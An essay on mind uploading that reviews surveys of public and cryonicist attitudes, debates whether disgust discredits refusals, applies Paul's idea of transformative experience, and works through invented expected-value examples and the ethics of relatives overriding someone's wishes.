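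The obvious explanation for the result about the afterlife is that someone who expects to live on after death has less to gain from uploading, and more to lose if the soul can't follow them into the computer. A refusal on those grounds derives from a belief about souls, as did the refusal of the man who wanted to keep his soul with him.

It's harder to say why people who feel their lives matter approve less of uploading. They may think a life has to end to have the meaning it does, or they may already be content and feel less need for a second life.

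### What people want for themselves

Thornton and colleagues did ask people about their own wishes. They built a website that told the stories of two fictional uploads, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. The 128 participants spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying. In a 2020 online survey of 82 people, just over a quarter had said they would, and almost twice as many had said they wouldn't.

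Thornton and colleagues describe this as growing support. But samples this small could differ by that much by chance, and the later group had just spent over an hour with two sympathetic characters. Without a control group that skipped the stories, nobody can tell whether opinion had shifted independently or because of the website.

The other answers are more useful for understanding what people object to. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. Most said they would be troubled at no longer being strictly human, but most also thought life as an upload would be worth living. Just over half wanted a physical body, and living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. Few people found a robot body appealing either. The researchers suggest asking about organic and partly organic bodies in future, which would help separate a dislike of metal and plastic from a wish to have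 a body at all.

Participants also ranked their three biggest worries from a list, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Mental abuse or torture scored highest, with 95 points, followed by life losing its meaning with 71. Hacking and being "just a copy or clone" each scored 66, and having no physical body scored only 36. Among the benefits, being there for loved ones after death scored highest, with 165 points, followed by greater happiness with 98.

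Most of the leading worries were about what might happen to an upload, and better laws or engineering could remove some of them. But the list didn't include an objection to silicon as such, so Beth's sister would have had to tick something else, perhaps "against natural laws", which scored 57.

People involved in cryonics have a more practical interest in the question. In 2022 Max Marty ran a survey that 244 people answered. Most came from online groups interested in cryonics, according to Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists*. Roy's *Great Cryonics Survey of 2022* also advertised it on LessWrong, where people discuss uploading more than most people do. So the answers don't represent the public, and they may not represent cryonicists who stay off the internet.

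Even among respondents to *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, only about half said that a digital copy made from a destructive brain scan would be them in the ways that matter. Marty writes that most people he has met on either side think the other side is deluded.

About 45% of those who answered said that non-organic systems can't be conscious even in principle, and the other 55% think they can. On another question, about 60% said consciousness could be created on silicon, so the wording may have changed a few answers. Half said that a digital copy would be them. If nobody who rules out conscious silicon gave that answer, then about nine in ten of the remaining 55% must have. In that case, doubts about consciousness, rather than identity, would explain most of the resistance in this group. But that's only a guess without knowing how each person answered the questions about consciousness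 and identity.

Marty also asked people how much they would care about later versions of themselves. For a version living 200 years after a destructive upload, 43% said they would care just as much as they do about themselves today. Marty finds this baffling. He asks whether these people would really be as willing to take a 1% chance of dying today as to have the upload take a 1% chance of dying in 200 years. Someone who hesitates over this question may have misreported their own preference. They might believe that the upload would be them, and conclude that they must care about it equally without checking whether they do.

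Larger polls have asked about related ideas. TechRadar's *‘Our mind isn’t a dataset’* reports that the company EduBrain asked 3,000 people whether they wanted to use AI to preserve themselves after death. A third of millennials, a quarter of Generation Z and a tenth of Generation X said yes. But an AI that imitates someone from their messages is more like a talking portrait than an upload, and a person could want one for their grandchildren without expecting to survive in it. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* found that few Americans would want a computer chip in their brain to make them think better, which suggests many are wary of changes much smaller than uploading.

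### Does disgust discredit a refusal?

An enthusiast might use the Helsinki results to argue that people who refuse to upload are mistaken:

1. People who are easily disgusted condemn uploading more.
2. So disgust is making them condemn it.
3. Disgust helps people avoid infection and unsuitable partners, and isn't a guide to whether uploading is wrong or bad for anyone.
4. So their objection to uploading is a mistake.

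Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to discredit an opinion by explaining where it came from.

The correlation between being easily disgusted by sex and being suspicious of uploading is weak evidence that the disgust causes the suspicion. A strict upbringing might cause both. If uploading disgusted people the way rotten meat does, we might also expect people who are easily disgusted by sources of disease to object more, and they didn't.

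Some people also defend disgust as a guide. Laakasuo and colleagues mention Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics and largely based his opposition to such technologies on his own disgust. He called it the "wisdom of repugnance", meaning that horror can alert people to something wrong before they can explain it. That may happen sometimes, since most people are horrified by cannibalism and would struggle to explain fully why. But people have also felt horror at marriages between races, and they were wrong. Disgust may be a reason to look harder for an objection, but it can't replace one.

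The biggest problem is that the argument applies to beliefs, and a preference isn't a belief. If a man thinks the scientist did something wrong only because the story made him queasy, he has no good reason for his opinion, though it could still be true. But if he simply doesn't want to be uploaded, he isn't claiming anything that his disgust could have led him to get wrong. Similarly, people who dislike oysters because of the texture aren't mistaken about disliking them.

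He could still be wrong about why he refuses. If he says uploading insults human dignity, but would accept once the thought stopped making him feel sick, he has mistaken the cause of his refusal, like the students who complained about the cold teacher's accent. Or disgust might have helped form his preference years ago without sustaining it now.

The Helsinki studies can't distinguish these cases because they compare easily disgusted people with other people, and don't follow anyone whose disgust goes away. They therefore leave open whether anyone's refusal is basic.

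If the argument worked, it would also work against enthusiasts. Approval of uploading was associated with fear of death in one study and with Machiavellianism in another. A refuser could say that enthusiasts believe uploads would be conscious only because they fear death. That may be true of some of them, but their fear doesn't make their arguments for functionalism any better or worse.

### Would more science fiction change people's minds?

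Of these influences, familiarity with science fiction seems the most likely to change over time. An effect of familiarity would also fit the experiments in which people came to like unfamiliar things after seeing them more often. In the Finnish library studies, women approved of the scientist less than men did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared men and women with similar interest in science fiction. If stories about uploading make people more comfortable with it, many people who now refuse may become more willing as the idea becomes ordinary.

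But people who already like the thought of living in a computer will probably choose to read more novels about it than people who find it dismal. The Helsinki group measured interest in science fiction and approval of uploading at the same sitting, so their results fit either explanation. Much science fiction about uploading is also frightening. The game *Soma*, for example, takes place after a disaster has left almost nothing of humanity but brain scans.

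A novel can make the scanner seem less strange without teaching the reader anything, so even if stories change people's minds, that wouldn't show which answer was the mistake. To test whether stories have a lasting effect, researchers could give randomly chosen people a few hopeful novels about uploads, give others novels about something else, and ask everyone again six months later. They could also ask the readers who changed their minds what they now believed that they hadn't before.

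## How should someone decide about uploading when unsure of their own preference?

Nobody will have to act on their opinion of uploading soon. The largest brain map so far is of a male fruit fly, and researchers published it only in September 2026, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The nearest thing to an uploaded animal is also a fly. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain of about 140,000 neurons steering a virtual body that walks, cleans itself and eats. But Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the model largely leaves out learning, and that the engineers chose by hand how the brain's signals move the body. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) then connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk like a fly, so lifelike movement is weak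 evidence that anyone has copied a fly. Eon's head of engineering agrees in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company hasn't made a full copy.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. The median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in theory use an animal's brain, preserved under ideal conditions, to build an emulation that kept the animal's long-term memories. This rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, with a 10% chance by 2075. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay published by Asimov Press, a researcher who spent a year studying the field expects one within a few decades.

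Respondents disagreed more than the 40% figure suggests. On the related question of whether anyone could read even some memories from a preserved brain, answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Of those the researchers reached by email, only about 7% of the general neuroscientists and 12% of the memory experts responded. One of the researchers works for a foundation concerned with preserving people for possible revival. The question behind the 40% figure was about memory and behaviour, so someone could answer "100%" and still doubt that the emulation would be conscious or the same individual.

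### Choosing to become a vampire

Even if the engineering worked, a person might not know enough about life as an upload to choose it. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire and gives you only a few moments to decide. You have met many vampires, and they all love being vampires. A friend who has converted says he is sure you would be happy, but you have to become a vampire to understand why.

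Paul thinks such a choice teaches a person what the new life is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes what they care about most. Paul calls an experience that does both "transformative." The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses durian as a smaller example of the first effect, since hearing that the fruit smells of dead rats doesn't tell you what it tastes like or whether you will enjoy it.

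This is a problem for calculations like Ann's, which need a value for each outcome. Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience* that Paul thinks we value a future largely by imagining living it. If we can't imagine it, we can't give it a value, so we can't do the calculation. If our preferences will change too, we also have to decide whether to use our current preferences or our future ones.

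Some philosophers reply that people can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that delights everyone who looks inside, although nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that people who rely on others' reports aren't choosing based on what the experience would be like for them, so they aren't choosing authentically. That standard of authenticity seems too demanding, since people rely on such reports every day when they accept hospital treatments.

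But the box works because others have looked inside, and the first person to upload will have no one to ask. Those who upload later will have to be careful about whom they ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Sarah Moss's point about childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't apply the 50% to herself. Similarly, if nine in ten uploads were happy, but nearly all of them had been science fiction readers who longed to upload, Beth's sister would learn little about how she would feel.

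Other critics say people can form an idea of a new experience from ones they have already had. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. People who have worn a virtual reality headset or used an artificial hand may likewise know something about having a virtual body. But nothing familiar is much like being paused for a year or meeting a copy of yourself.

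Paul's own solution is to choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like, whether or not it turns out well. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this, partly because a terrible experience could easily outweigh the value of finding out. The solution suits uploading especially badly, because if the upload isn't conscious, nobody discovers what being uploaded is like.

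The best reply to Paul is probably that what a life feels like is only one reason for choosing it. People can decide about uploading without imagining what it would feel like. A father might upload so he can finish raising his children, and a believer might refuse because she thinks God forbids it.

### Would a happy upload prove the refuser wrong?

Paul doubts what the vampires say because Dracula's bite may have distorted what they want. Suppose technicians mix up two patients and upload Beth's sister, and a year later her upload says she is delighted. The upload may not be conscious, in which case she feels no delight. The computer's owner may have adjusted her to be cheerful. Or she may have grown used to being an upload, as people grow used to many things they would never have chosen.

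Her relatives should ask what she is pleased about. If she says, "I thought I'd never taste food again, and I can," her refusal rested partly on a false belief, and the truth would have mattered to her before the scan. If she says she can't see why she ever cared about being flesh, she has changed. The woman who refused may have predicted that change and refused partly because of it.

If the sister had never uploaded, she might have been just as delighted with that choice at eighty. If she would have approved of whichever life she ended up with, her approval can't show which one she should have chosen. And if the enthusiast is miserable after uploading, that doesn't prove they never wanted to upload.

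A person may also deny that the later happiness would be theirs in the sense that matters. In one of Parfit's stories, a young Russian socialist fears that the fortune he will one day inherit will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Beth's sister could say the same about losing her attachment to living tissue, though the Russian was defending principles that affected other people.

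Richard Pettigrew would count the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. Beth now puts uploading at 40 and staying in her body at 60. Suppose that as an upload she would put them at 90 and 10. If *w* is the weight that she gives to the later self, uploading wins when

40(1 − *w*) + 90*w* > 60(1 − *w*) + 10*w*,

which is true whenever *w* is above 0.2. But that later self will exist only if Beth uploads. If she doesn't, there will be no upload to be disappointed. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational choice should take account of such later preferences at all. If it does, Beth seems to need some reason for giving the upload a vote that doesn't assume she will become it.

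### Thirty years or three hundred

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. Tom is healthy and can have 30 more years in his body or 300 as an upload. He thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the upload would be conscious and would be him.

uploading = 0.3 × 300 = 90 expected years

staying = 30 years.

Tom has always said that he wants to remain carbon, but he isn't sure what he means by it. He thinks it is probably fear of the scanner, which he would be happy to ignore. But he gives 0.4 credence to having a basic preference for living tissue, which would cut the value of each uploaded year by 90%. Then

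uploading = 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 90) = 54 + 3.6 = 57.6.

That is still well above 30. Tom would have to be about 74% sure of his preference for carbon before these figures favoured staying.

Tom might have other reasons to hesitate, though. The calculation treats 300 years as ten times as good as 30, and it gives no extra weight to the 70% chance of losing everything. Many people care more about the next few decades than about the twenty-third century. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, uploading would score 0.3 × √300 ≈ 5.2 and staying would score √30 ≈ 5.5, so Tom should stay even if he doesn't care what he is made of.

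The 0.3 also applies only if the scan produces a faithful emulation. If Tom had to decide before anyone had shown that this was possible, and used the neuroscientists' 40%, the 57.6 would drop to about 23.

### Adding up two accounts of the same person

To get 57.6, Tom counted a biological year as worth 1 whether or not he has the preference for carbon. The preference itself says only that one biological year is worth ten uploaded ones. He could just as well count an uploaded year as 1 in both cases, and a biological year as 10 if he prefers carbon. Then

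uploading = 0.3 × 300 = 90

staying = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (10 × 30) = 18 + 120 = 138,

and he should stay. Nothing about Tom has changed except the unit. In the first version, preferring carbon means that he would get very little out of life as an upload. In the second, it means that his body is ten times as precious to him as it would otherwise be.

Each account of Tom's preference determines how his options compare if that account is true, but not how much is at stake compared with the other account. He can't combine the two accounts until he knows that, so he needs something that is worth the same on both to serve as a common scale.

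A year in his body is a reasonable candidate. Tom made all his choices as a living man, and both accounts have to fit them. For example, if he has always been willing to give up about a year of life to keep smoking, that is true whichever account is right. This favours 57.6 over 138 but doesn't settle the matter, because on the carbon account he might value his cigarettes ten times as much too.

Pettigrew has the same difficulty when he compares Beth's 60 with the 90 of the upload she might become. He proposes a way of matching intervals on the two scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether any such comparison works. Until that is settled, a person should be suspicious of a decision that depends on the choice of unit.

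### Dying people and suffering uploads

Ruth, unlike Tom, has six months to live. If she has no preference for carbon, uploading offers her 90 expected years, compared with 0.5 if she doesn't upload. If she has the preference that Tom may have, uploading is worth 9, compared with the same 0.5. Both accounts favour uploading, so she can decide to upload without combining them or finding out which is true.

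Rachel McKinnon makes a related point about gender transition. Many people who are considering it suffer from severe depression, and if going on as they are is bad enough, they can rationally choose to transition without knowing exactly what it will be like. Similarly, Ruth doesn't need to imagine life as an upload in detail if she is confident it would be better than death.

She may not be confident of that. Some people would regard life in a computer as worse than no life, and a 90% discount doesn't capture their view, since it still makes every extra year worth something. An upload might also suffer. Suppose that in one in ten of the cases where Ruth survives, her 300 years are dreadful, and each dreadful year is as bad as ten good years are good. Then even without any preference for carbon,

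uploading = 0.27 × 300 − 0.03 × 300 × 10 = 81 − 90 = −9,

and she should take her six months. If a dreadful year were only as bad as one good year is good, the total would be 81 − 9 = 72. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and in this case it matters much more than Ruth's feelings about silicon.

Being able to end her life as an upload whenever she wanted would remove most of the danger. That depends on whoever controls the computer, and on laws that don't exist yet. The upload might also be conscious and suffer without being her. She may care about that possibility, even though it isn't counted in her own expected years.

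### Waiting

Unlike Ruth, Tom could postpone his decision. He was offered 30 years in his body or 300 as an upload, but if the scanner will still be available later, he could live in his body for 29 years and upload in the last one.

| Plan | Value if he has no preference for carbon | Value if he prefers carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Upload now | 90 | 9 |
| Never upload | 30 | 30 |
| Upload after 29 years | 29 + 90 = 119 | 29 + 9 = 38 |

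Waiting is the best plan in both columns, so Tom doesn't need a common scale either. His choice mostly no longer depends on knowing his own preference.

This assumes that nothing goes wrong in the meantime. Tom might die suddenly, or dementia might destroy the memories he wanted to keep. If he has no preference for carbon, waiting the full 29 years is better than uploading now only if his chance of reaching the scanner in good condition is above about 68%. He could improve that chance by uploading earlier, when his doctors begin to worry.

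Waiting also gives Tom time to learn. He could see whether early uploads keep their memories and whether the companies that run them treat them decently. He could ask himself the same questions every year, in different words, and notice whether his answers change. But he may never learn whether uploads are conscious. The years will also change him, so by the time he decides, he may not want what he wants now.

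If he stays in his body, he can reconsider uploading later, but he can't undo a scan that destroys his brain. A company might offer to put unhappy uploads back into living bodies, which would help. But on Paul's view the offer wouldn't make the choice fully reversible, because nobody can undo having had an experience that changed what they care about.

Ruth could also postpone the upload by having her brain preserved, but she couldn't think it over while she waited. The company Nectome is developing a method that fixes the brain with chemicals and stores it in the cold. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* notes that this can't keep the brain working or restore its activity. Somebody else would have to decide when, or whether, to start her again.

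### When may other people step in?

When someone is unsure about uploading, their relatives often have a firm view. Relatives can most easily justify correcting a false belief, as the engineer did by showing Ann better figures. They should be just as ready to correct mistakes that help their own side. For example, if a man signs up because he read that a company had "uploaded" a fly, relatives who favor uploading should tell him what the company's head of engineering said.

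Arguing goes further, because a friend who argues with Ann may be trying to change what she thinks is worth wanting. Ann still makes the decision, since she can examine the friend's reasons and reject them. But an argument can turn into pressure. Beth can weigh her husband's case if he makes it once, or whenever she asks, but if he makes it every night in tears, she may say yes just to make him stop.

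He could also try to reshape Beth's preference without giving her any reasons. He might ask her friends to mention happy uploads, and play her favourite song whenever one appears on television. Beth may do this to herself, or ask him to help. If he does it secretly, he bypasses her judgement.

The influence alone can't be wrong, because people who live together change each other's tastes all the time. A better test is whether he could tell her what he was doing. If he calls every evening because he misses her, and she grows fonder of the idea of uploading, he could tell her why he calls.

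Overriding a refusal is much harder to defend. Suppose Beth's sister is unconscious and dying, and has written that nobody is to upload her. Her relatives say she was wrong about what she wanted, and cite experiments in which people misjudged their own preferences. Those experiments show that people can make this mistake, but they don't show that she did. Her relatives could also be wrong about what she wanted, especially since they badly want her back. Even if she thanked them after being uploaded, that wouldn't justify their decision, because the scan itself might have made her grateful.

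Doctors in many countries accept a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, even when they expect the patient to die and think the patient's reason is false. They accept it because the decision is the patient's, whether or not the patient has perfect self-knowledge. The case for overriding a refusal to upload is weaker, because doctors know how to give a transfusion and no one yet knows how to upload a person.

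Ann's case would be harder. Suppose she wrote, "Don't upload me unless the chance of surviving is above 0.6," and good evidence for 0.8 arrives the day after she loses consciousness. Her relatives could then upload her and reasonably say that they were following her instructions. If she had left no instructions and had just remarked once that scans were unreliable, they would be guessing, since she may have had other reasons that she never mentioned or didn't know about. Anyone with a view about uploading would do well to write down what would change it, or that nothing would, as Beth's sister could.

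Relatives can also try to override a yes. If a healthy man is about to enter a scanner that will destroy his brain, it seems fair to make him wait a few weeks and ask him again. He would lose little by waiting, and he can't undo the scan. If he still wants it, the chance that he is wrong about himself is no better a reason to stop him than it was to upload Beth's sister. Ruth has only six months left, so even a few weeks might be too long for her.
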